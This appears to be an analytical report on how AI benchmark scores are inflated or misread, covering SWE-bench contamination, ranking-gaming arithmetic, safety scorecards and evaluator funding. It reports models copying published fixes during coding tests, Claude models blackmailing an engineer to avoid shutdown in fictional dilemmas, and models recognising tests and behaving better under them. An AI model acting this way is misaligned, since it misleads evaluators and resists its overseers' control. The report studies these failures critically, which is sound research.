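*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) initially showed models only a task's identification number and a few details from the bug report. Every model tested showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it could recall parts of the fix or the hidden tests. The 18% figure is more convincing because the weaker kinds of recall include naming the right file, which a model can sometimes guess. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks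 and up to 53% of the time elsewhere.

SWE-bench's original creators argued that contamination had little effect, according to *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025). They found no link between a task's difficulty and the date of its fix, whereas memorization should have made older tasks easier. This check was sensible for models whose training data ended partway through the period the tasks covered. It can't rule out contamination in current models, because their training data extends past the date of every task.

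There is strong evidence that models were trained on many of these tasks, but nobody has shown how many points this adds to their scores. A model may have memorized a fix that it could also have produced without training on it.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. *SWE Atlas* reports that for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic instead screened SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks for signs of memorization and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores. This preserves some comparison with older models, but readers have to trust the developer's choice of which tasks to exclude.

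### The trouble with the replacement

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, because its checks had found less contamination there and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety also adopted it for a public dashboard, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The software company Verdent dates this audit to 8 July 2026.

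The top score was too high to have come from sound tasks alone. OpenAI's automated review, with human supervision, classified 27.4% of the tasks as broken. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would have scored 72.6%, so the leader must have passed broken tasks worth at least 7.7 points. Tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes could explain up to 4.1 of those points. The rest came from tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. The model may have guessed what these tests required, remembered the original solution or looked it up.

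In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined runs of SWE-bench Pro for Cursor, a maker of coding software. Claude Opus 4.8 had found the published fix on the web or in the project's history in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Jain removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6's score fell by less than a percentage point.

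Part of the drop may reflect the loss of legitimate help, such as online documentation. Cursor also prefers its own private benchmark, which gives it a reason to criticize public ones, but it reported the largest drop for its own model. Unlike contamination, this problem is fairly simple to fix, since an evaluator can block access to the sources without retraining any models. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from project histories.

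### How many tests a developer must train on

Composite rankings look harder to game because no single benchmark decides them. Gordienko and colleagues used the theory of elections to calculate how much harder. They treated each benchmark as a voter and each model as a candidate, so training on a benchmark is like bribing a voter to rank one candidate first.

They applied this to two collections of tests: MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, with 4,507 models and 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tests the median model would have to train on to reach first place.

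| How the ranking combines the tests | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority (matching or beating each rival on at least half of the tests) | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate (average share of models matched or beaten on each test) | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The calculation assumes that training on a test produces a perfect score and doesn't lower the model's other scores. Real contamination is usually less effective, so a cheating developer might need to train on more tests than calculated. But a model already near the top would generally need fewer. On MMLU, 14% of the models could have reached first place under the average-score rule by training on five subjects or fewer.

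Gordienko and colleagues also proved that choosing the cheapest set of tests is NP-hard when a ranking uses the mean win rate, so no known method can solve every such problem quickly as the number of tests grows. This offers limited protection because it describes the worst case, and actual rankings are small. A ranking with nine benchmarks has only 2⁹ = 512 possible sets, which a computer can check almost instantly. The researchers found exact answers for both collections with standard software. A developer could also use any set it can afford, even if a cheaper one exists.

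The proof doesn't cover average scores at all, and for those the best strategy is simple. The developer trains on the tests with the most room for improvement until the gains cover its deficit. If Gᵢ is the possible gain on test i and wᵢ is the test's weight, it needs

w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … ≥ the leader's score − its own score

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 3 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index. A 20-point gain on a single benchmark with a 15% weight would have closed that gap (0.15 × 20 = 3). Private tasks and held-out answers make it harder to achieve such a gain by cheating, so they probably protect the index more than the number of benchmarks does.

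Evaluators could switch to the mean win rate, but a model's win rate depends on which other models are in the ranking. Adding a weak model can therefore change the order of the strong ones. Stanford's HELM project used win rates at first and moved to average scores in 2025, partly for this reason.

### A search for the effect across many benchmarks

If developers often trained toward the tests they report, their models should look better on those tests than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) checked for this and found no statistically significant difference. Three of its five authors worked at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

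Their method puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The full dataset had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and a computer found the values that fit it best.

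To test for gaming, the researchers counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight leading developers had ever reported a score on it. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tended to be newer and harder. This left nine reported benchmarks and ten unreported ones. They estimated each model's capability twice, once from each group. They placed one benchmark in both groups to link the two scales, and repeated the calculation with different choices of that benchmark.

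On average, the models' capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. Leading models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, so the difference equals two to three months of progress. The researchers divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance produced a gap that large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, well above the usual threshold of 0.05 for statistical significance.

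This is good evidence against very large and widespread inflation in that period, but the test could have missed a moderate effect. The average p-value implies that a gap would have needed to be roughly 0.2 to 0.25 units to be statistically significant. That is four to six months of progress, more than enough to change the order of competing models at a launch. The observed gap was also in the direction that gaming would produce.

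The two groups are a rough guide to what developers trained for. A company may report a benchmark it never targeted, or target one and leave it out after a poor result. Either would make the groups more alike and hide part of any effect of targeting. Practice with a common question format could also raise scores in both groups.

Inflation that all developers share is even harder to detect. If every model gained about the same amount on a benchmark through contamination, most of that gain would show up as an underestimate of the benchmark's difficulty. Averaging across models can also hide one developer's gains on one test. In the paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 does better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which could reflect real coding strength, contamination or both.

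The choice of data may have reduced the effect further. Ho and colleagues preferred models that weren't heavily optimized for a single benchmark and left out the many agent systems built specifically for SWE-bench Verified. That makes sense for measuring general progress, but it removes some of the most likely examples of the gaming the test was meant to detect. The results also predate the models of 2026.

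### Is the training timed for launches?

None of these studies measured when the training took place, so they don't link it to the launch window. Much of the contamination in SWE-bench Verified probably came from public code that developers collected for the first stage of training, long before they announced a model. Poolside saw a score jump in a weekend, so a last-minute push is possible, but that jump was an accident and the team investigated it.

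Developers could test for such a push by running saved versions of a model from its final months of training on both the benchmarks in the launch announcement and unpublished tests of the same skills and similar difficulty. If the developer was training for the launch, scores on the announced benchmarks should rise faster than scores on the unpublished tests in the last few weeks. A gap that was already there months earlier would suggest that the cause was the training data or a longer-running effort. Outsiders can't run this test because they usually see only the released version.

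## Safety results on public scorecards

Developers try to do well on the tests that people cite, and few of those tests concern safety. If safety results were as prominent at launch as coding and mathematics results, developers would have more reason to make their models safer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies twice a year, is based on this argument. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, wants to make safety practices "visible and comparable" so that companies that neglect them risk their reputations.

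The earlier example of a developer with a fixed amount of effort shows how this could work. Let a be the share of effort spent on capability and b the share spent on safety. Attention to capability scores is worth w√a to the developer, and attention to safety scores is worth v√b. The developer's best split is then

a/b = ((1 + w) / (1 + v))²

When w = 1, safety gets 20% of the effort if nobody pays attention to safety scores (v = 0), 36% if v = 0.5, and 50% if v = 1.

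The argument only works if people notice the safety score when they judge a launch. They must also be able to compare it with rivals' scores, since otherwise a developer gains little by doing better. The score also has to be hard to raise without making the model safer, or developers will put their extra effort into the score alone.

### How little safety appears at launch

In the 2025 launch announcements that Baack and colleagues collected, developers left out bias and safety results and put them in model cards instead. Few people read model cards, and they are hard to compare.

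Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, looked at which results developers had reported for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Developers reported 36 of 63 possible results on nine capability benchmarks, but five of 63 on nine benchmarks for safety and related qualities. Three of those five were for Claude Opus 4.5. The companies test for safety internally, but they rarely publish results on the same benchmarks as their rivals.

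Stanford HAI found that the independent scorecards from Artificial Analysis, Epoch AI and Arena mostly measure abilities such as reasoning and coding rather than safety. AA-Omniscience is a partial exception, but it doesn't test whether a model would help a criminal. Some safety qualities are hard to score the same way for every use. For example, a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a medical one. That is a weaker reason to leave out jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, because evaluators can try the same tricks on every model.

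*Who Evaluates AI’s Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of what developers disclose, though it covers the social impact of AI, a wider subject than safety. It examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 sources that appeared after release, 152 of them entirely from outsiders. Each was scored on its coverage of seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labor behind data and moderation. The developers' reports covered these topics thinly, and their coverage of environmental impact and bias had declined over time. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

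Part of that contrast comes from the method. The researchers found outside work by searching for the seven topics, so nearly all of it was bound to cover at least one. They collected developers' reports for each model, whatever the reports contained. The decline over time doesn't have this problem because it comes from comparing developers' reports with earlier ones, although new companies that disclose little may have contributed to the decline.

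Outsiders also can't supply everything that developers leave out, because only the developer knows where its training data came from, what the training cost and who did the moderation work. Reuel and colleagues learned in interviews that developers often gave such disclosures low priority unless disclosure helped sell the product or satisfied a regulator. This fits the argument for safety scorecards fairly well, since it suggests that developers would report more if buyers asked.

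### Grading companies

The Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, published in July 2026, grades nine companies rather than individual models. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models before release and how it protects whistleblowers. They also sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Each expert graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each area and then across the six areas.

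| Company | Score | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

The institute rounds scores down to letter grades, which can make small differences look important. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C, but it missed a C+ by 0.02 points. The institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer since December. It keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed or calculate a margin of error. The 1.34-point gap between Anthropic and Meta is probably too large for rounding or a new reviewer to explain.

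The models' behavior in tests accounts for little of the grade. Four of the 37 indicators are safety benchmarks, and they share one of the six areas with five other indicators. If the experts weighted all nine equally, the benchmarks would make up 4/9 × 1/6, or about 7%, of the overall score.

Much of the rest depends on what companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and that a company with poor safety practices is hard to distinguish from one that reveals little. One indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The institute also lists ways for each company to raise its grade with "relatively modest effort". For example, it advises Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to publish a whistleblower policy. Such a policy would protect employees if the company honored it, but publishing it could raise the grade before anyone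 knew whether the company did.

### Testing models

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops benchmarks, tests the models themselves. Its AILuminate safety benchmark sends a model hazardous requests in 12 categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and a group of AI judges decides whether the answers break a published standard. The benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, some public for practice and the rest secret for the official test. A model receives one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent". The models that Stanford HAI listed as "very good" included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Microsoft's Phi 4, both from 2024, so these grades were little help in judging a launch in 2026.

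A second benchmark measures resistance to jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, chose 264 hazardous requests, 24 from each of 11 categories, and sent them to eight models. They then disguised the same requests with known tricks, such as asking the model to play a role, and sent them again. The main result is the resilience gap:

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers to disguised requests

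On average, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

The gap was much larger for the smaller models. The three with 31 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training) had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally in the 7.57-point average, the other five averaged about (8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 = −0.5 points. The attacks therefore had almost no effect on the larger models overall, and three of those models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one.

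Maple and colleagues don't treat this result as proof of robustness. The larger models may have resisted the attacks, but they may also have misunderstood the disguised requests or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. The AI judges also tended to mark safe answers as unsafe, which could have affected the result.

A small gap can be misleading for a simpler reason, as three imaginary models show.

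| Model | Safe answers to plain requests | Safe answers to disguised requests | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 90% | 8 points |
| B | 75% | 73% | 2 points |
| C, which refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Model A has the largest gap, but it is much safer than B and, unlike C, useful. Readers therefore need to see the gap beside the model's basic safety score and capability scores.

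The results are also imprecise. If a model gives unsafe answers to 11% of 264 requests, the standard error of that rate is about 1.9 percentage points. For the same rate in a single category with 24 requests, the standard error is 6.4 points, more than half the rate. MLCommons withholds each model's results by category partly because it can't yet give reliable margins of error. It also keeps the attacks secret so that developers can't train against them.

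All eight models were open-weight, so the benchmark hasn't covered the closed models that lead most launch scorecards. Other tests do cover closed models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents a public ranking that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched in July. It compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break their safeguards. HELM Safety, a Stanford collection of five benchmarks, covers most of the big developers but no longer separates their models well, because most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1.

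### Press coverage and developers' responses

The AI Safety Index gets plenty of press coverage, probably because its school-style grades are easy to understand. On 7 July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) and WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) both led with the companies' weakened promises. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), an AFP story, appeared the next day. Fortune had covered the December edition in Kulp's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (2025), which had the worst grades in its headline.

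eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned in August that the scores, including Anthropic's C+, don't certify how safely individual models such as Claude perform.

The index is also published on its own schedule. Grok 4.5 came out a day after the first stories about the index. A reporter covering the launch could have mentioned xAI's F, but the grade didn't cover the new model because the institute had stopped collecting evidence five weeks earlier.

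MLCommons' results are harder to turn into news because a resilience gap takes a paragraph to explain. An earlier version of the jailbreak benchmark also identified models only by number, according to Stanford HAI, so its scores couldn't hurt a company's reputation.

There is little evidence that developers have changed their practices because of their scores. Of the eight companies that the institute graded in both December and July, only Meta improved, while three stayed level and four declined. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, a document on how a company identifies and handles serious risks from its models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated theirs, but approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU could explain all five companies' changes.

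Other changes were for the worse. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one. The index may still have some effect, since companies might have done worse without it. Its two new indicators, on military work and on responses to safety incidents, could provide a partial test. If grades influence companies, their conduct in these areas should improve faster than it did before the institute began grading it.

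### Training for a safety test

One safety test clearly changed how a developer trained its models, but the developer had created the test itself. In 2025, Anthropic published a study of how models from several companies behaved in fictional dilemmas. Some, including Anthropic's own Claude 4 models, would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this.

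The researchers started with benchmark targeting. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios like those in the test, in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well. They measured how often it misbehaved in three test dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

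The improvement was small until they chose examples in which the model also discussed its ethics and values. They then tried examples less like the test, in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behavior | About 30 million | 15% |
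| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning as well | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods did equally well on the test, but the model trained to give advice did better on a broader automated assessment of Claude's behavior. Direct training on scenarios like the test had lowered the test score without reducing misbehavior in separate audits.

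Anthropic had already released models trained on such scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from those it was trained on, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received this training. A scorecard with only the blackmail result would have made Sonnet 4.5 look safer than it was. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

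The quality of the advice strongly affected misbehavior on the test. Claude normally rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped that step, misbehavior rose to 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories were about blackmail.

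Related work by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suggests that two models given identical training in good behavior can still adopt different values if researchers first trained them on different descriptions of their intended character. The models could behave alike in cases similar to their shared training and differently elsewhere, so one kind of test may not be enough to show which values a model has adopted.

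These results are partly encouraging for supporters of safety scorecards, because a bad safety result led a developer to look for and find better training. But the developer could tell the good method from the bad one only because it also ran tests it hadn't trained the model for. A developer that cared mainly about the published score could have stopped at 85 million tokens and announced a rate of 1%.

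The experiments used older Claude models, which Anthropic both trained and assessed. The main finding is still fairly credible because it counts against a method Anthropic had used in its own products. However, it doesn't apply to every safety test. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak, because the only aim then is to fix the tested behavior.

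### Safety scores that follow capability

A safety score can also rise without any work on safety, because the model has become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' results on safety benchmarks with a general capability score calculated from standard tests. More capable models reliably did better on several popular safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. On others, the relationship was weak or reversed, partly because more capable models know more that could help someone make a weapon.

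If scores on a safety benchmark mostly rise with a model's general capability, publishing them gives developers no new reason to work on safety. They can train a more capable model, as they would have done anyway, and present the higher score as progress on safety.

A safety gain that comes from capability can still protect people, since a model that knows more medicine should give fewer dangerous answers about drug doses. The correlations also describe models that are now at least two years old. And evaluators can subtract the part of a safety score that capability predicts. Suppose that, across many models, 10 extra points of capability usually come with 8 extra points on a safety benchmark. If a new model gains 10 points in capability and 9 in safety, only 1 of the 9 is more than its capability would predict, and a scorecard could print both the 9 and the 1.

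Recent evidence is mixed. The larger models in MLCommons' jailbreak test resisted attacks better than the smaller ones, which fits the pattern Ren and colleagues described, but eight models are too few to establish it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by contrast, reports that the safeguards of two leading models held while those of two others broke easily. All four models were highly capable, so the difference probably reflects how much their developers had invested in safeguards. Publishing such scores gives developers a reason to invest more.

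### Models that recognize a test

Even a well-designed safety test can mislead if a model behaves differently when tested. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behavior accordingly.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real dilemmas but always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the test's dilemmas as tests, its published rate of misbehavior is 10%. If its successor recognizes 90% of them but otherwise behaves the same, the rate falls to 2%, although customers are no safer.

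The error can also make a model look worse than it is. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude read the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude, a detail that would hardly matter in an office.

Publicity makes a test easier for models to recognize, because descriptions of famous tests end up in training data. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models that had finished their first stage of training before Anthropic published the blackmail test, but evaluators of newer models can't do the same. The case for safety scorecards depends on people citing the same tests from launch to launch, but the more they cite a test, the more likely the next models are to recognize it.

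## How evaluators protect their scores and who pays them

Developers can train for a public test, and models can learn to recognize one, so evaluators now keep more of their tasks secret. In early September, Artificial Analysis doubled the share of its Intelligence Index that comes from held-out test sets, to make the index harder to game. By the end of October, that share had grown by another half.

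| Version of the index | Held-out share | Main reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (June) | 20% | |
| 4.2 (4 September) | 40% | AA-Briefcase joined, and older private tests gained weight |
| 4.3 (later in September) | 45% | AutomationBench-AA joined |
| 5 (27 October) | 60% | FrontierCode 2.0 joined |

"Held-out" covers several arrangements. The physics test CritPt counted as held-out in version 4.2 because its solutions were secret, but a developer that had the questions could still pay physicists to solve them. FrontierCode's tasks are secret from most developers, but Cognition, which wrote and owns them, sells a coding agent and trains its own coding models.

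### Who sees the secret questions

A closed model runs on its developer's computers or a cloud company's, so the evaluator has to send its questions there. A developer that wanted to collect them would have to find them among its customers' requests and break any promise it had made about customers' data. Early access before a release makes the questions much easier to find, because the evaluator often reaches the model through a private endpoint, a connection that the developer opens only to users it has chosen.

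Artificial Analysis sends the questions without answers, but it has to give the AI graders the correct answers or the grading rubric, which creates a second possible leak. On AA-Omniscience, FrontierCode and AA-Briefcase, which make up 45 of the 60 percentage points, those graders come from companies that the index ranks.

There is no evidence that any developer has used this material. An evaluator could close the gap by grading with an open-weight model on its own machines. Artificial Analysis used an open-weight grader, Qwen3 235B, for one of its tests until August, when it switched to an OpenAI model.

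Keeping questions secret also hides an evaluator's mistakes. OpenAI found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and FutureHouse found the doubtful answers in Humanity's Last Exam, because outsiders could read the questions. Private tests have faults too. Artificial Analysis corrected ambiguous and erroneous questions when it revised AA-Omniscience in October, but it had published only 600 of the 6,000 questions, so outsiders could not have spotted errors in the rest.

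A public sample helps somewhat, since outsiders can read it to judge the quality of the questions. Artificial Analysis chose the new sample for AA-Omniscience so that models score similarly on the public and private questions. The evaluator can also watch for a model that scores much higher on the public questions, which would suggest that its developer trained on them.

Comparing scores on public and private questions only catches large effects. Suppose there are 600 public and 3,000 private questions, and a model answers about half of each correctly. The standard error of the gap is √(0.25/600 + 0.25/3,000), or 2.2 percentage points, so a gap needs to be about 4.5 points to stand out from chance variation. The comparison can miss large effects too, because Spiesberger and colleagues showed in experiments that practice on half of a test can raise scores equally on both halves, which would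 leave no gap.

A better check would be to let an auditor with no stake in the results read the private tasks in confidence and publish an error rate.

### The mystery shopper policy

A private endpoint raises another doubt, because the model behind it may not be the one customers will get. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that his company, Artificial Analysis, addresses this by running its intelligence and speed tests through accounts registered outside its own web domain, so that developers can't tell who the customer is. It tells the labs about this "mystery shopper" policy. Hill-Smith said none had objected, since each wants to believe that its competitors can't manipulate the results either.

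The policy would quickly expose a case like Llama 4 on Arena, where nobody could download the ranked model. It can also catch honest changes, such as those OpenAI made to GPT-6.2 Astra in the last days before launch. A different score on the second run is therefore a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove deception.

Comparing the version a developer supplied with the public one would miss small differences. Artificial Analysis aims for a margin of about one point either way when it repeats its tests on the same model. Two runs each have that margin, so the difference between them has a margin of about √2 × 1 = 1.4 points. A developer could probably supply a version one point better than the public one without being detected, and one point has separated first place from second on the index.

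A developer could also recognize an anonymous test from the requests themselves, because Artificial Analysis publishes its prompt templates and 40% of the index uses public tasks. The developer could then give those requests extra computing power. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers caught the company by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An evaluator could reword its tasks for the anonymous run and see whether the score changed, though the rewording itself would cause some of the difference.

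The policy also works only after release. The launch-day score comes from the private endpoint, and most readers will have seen it before anyone can check it. Evaluators could print the date of the anonymous retest beside each score, so readers could at least tell which scores had passed.

### Replacing worn-out tests

Evaluators also retire tests that have become too easy. In January, Artificial Analysis dropped three of them (MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench and AIME 2025), and the top scores on its index fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. The company's version history lists nine versions of the index between January and November, four of which began in September.

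Hill-Smith told Latent Space that there was "no silver bullet" for benchmark targeting other than building new tests. But Lambert (2026) wrote in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard," meaning that developers have a clearer method for raising scores than anyone has for writing a meaningful test of the best models.

Removing easy questions widens the gaps between leading models' scores. For version 5, Artificial Analysis removed 30 of the 70 questions in the new CritPt because seven leading models had solved them on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would also get the other 30 right, their scores on the full set would be (0.72 × 40 + 30) / 70 = 84% and (0.61 × 40 + 30) / 70 = 78%, so the revision would widen the gap from 6 points to 11. This makes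 the difference between the models easier to measure, but a reader may think the difference itself has grown.

New tests can also change which model is ahead. At launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was level with its GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A day later, version 4.2 of the Artificial Analysis scorecard put Astra four points ahead of Sol. In version 4.3, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, and Sol scored 47. Both revisions came within one month, and the models were the same throughout.

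Part of the shift comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which replaced an older version of the test in 4.3. Astra scored 19.2 percentage points higher than Sol on it, which adds 1.9 points to Astra's lead at the test's 10% weight. The revisions don't look like favoritism toward OpenAI, because Anthropic's models took first and second place on the biggest addition, AA-Briefcase. But an evaluator that can move the leaders by five points has a lot of discretion, so it matters more who pays it.

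Artificial Analysis said in September that it had "deliberately held back" updates to keep its index stable through recent major launches. A stable index lets readers compare models released in the same month and stops an evaluator from changing the rules after seeing a particular model's results.

The restraint was voluntary, though, and ended the day after one of the year's biggest launches. Artificial Analysis said it couldn't wait for version 5 because the leading models were improving so fast. That is a fair reason, since an index full of saturated tests is stable but useless. Publishing a schedule of index updates would remove the suspicion about timing, but launches are now so frequent that any update would fall close to a launch.

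Evaluators could instead publish every new model's score on both the old and new versions for a month or two. They would have to pay for some extra tests, but readers could see how much of a change in score came from the revision. Artificial Analysis took a different approach by launching a separate Progress Index, which puts models from different periods on one continuous scale.

### Rules on attempts

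The Intelligence Index averages a fixed number of tries at each task, which keeps a single lucky try from inflating the score. FrontierCode uses software to scan the record of each attempt and gives a zero to any attempt flagged for looking up the solution. This addresses the copying Jain found in SWE-bench Pro, but the software can't detect a solution that the model reproduces from its training data, because nothing in the record would look unusual.

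Even if every model gets the same number of attempts, a developer can still test many models and release only one. Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena publish every submitted result, and requiring all evaluators to do so would prevent this. But it would also end the sale of private benchmarks, because AI companies would be unlikely to pay evaluators for them if the results became public.

### What Artificial Analysis sells

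"No one pays to be on the website," Hill-Smith told Latent Space, and Cameron said that customers can't pay for better results. The company had just over 20 employees at the time. Its main customers are large businesses that subscribe to reports to help them choose AI products, and companies that build AI and pay for private benchmarking. Because its customers range from chip makers to companies that only use AI, it may depend less on the labs than an evaluator that sells only to labs.

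Artificial Analysis evaluates AI models and has also offered paid support for AI launches. Its highlights report for the third quarter of 2025 advertised subscriptions, starting at $3,000 a quarter, for "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises". One of the services was "AI Launch Support", which offered "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation" to strengthen a customer's launch.

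This doesn't contradict the promise about the website, because a customer could pay for help presenting a score it would have received anyway. But a company that sells launch support benefits when its customers' launches go well, and a low score can spoil a launch. Readers would trust the arrangement more easily if the evaluator marked on its public scorecard which developers were paying customers.

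Early investors in Artificial Analysis also have ties to a developer it scores. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, who funded the company through their AI Grant program, both joined Meta in 2025, and Meta's models appear on the index. An investor's later job is a weak reason to doubt a score, particularly as the company publishes the weights and settings behind its scores, but a footnote disclosing the tie would be easy to add.

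Credit rating agencies had a stronger version of this problem. Bond issuers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and before the 2008 financial crisis the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. The agencies had argued that they would never risk their reputations for one customer. AI evaluators can make the same argument with somewhat more justification, because developers don't pay for the public score and anyone can rerun the public tests. But the move to private held-out tasks, which outsiders can't rerun, has made readers more dependent on the evaluator's honesty.

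### Arena's customers

Arena's commercial business is much larger. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that uses visitors' votes to analyze a model's strengths and weaknesses. Its customers include model developers, according to a Chinese news story, IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that by June 2026 the service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

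Arena's latest revenue figure is from October, when the company said its annualized revenue had passed $100 million, up from $30 million in January. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion at that time. The revenue figure doesn't show how much comes from the labs Arena ranks. If ten labs supplied half of it in equal shares, each would pay $5 million a year, enough that losing one would hurt Arena financially.

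The two firms that led the October investment have also invested in developers whose models are ranked. Khosla Ventures was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025. Because the firms' interests conflict, OpenAI and Anthropic have some reassurance against bias, but a small lab without a well-connected investor does not.

Arena has less control over its scores than most evaluators because the public casts the votes. But it decides how often visitors see each model, how many private variants a developer may test, and when a preliminary score becomes final. Its dispute with Singh and colleagues was about these decisions. A paying lab could benefit without any false score if Arena kept rules that suit large developers, even if Arena sincerely believed in those rules.

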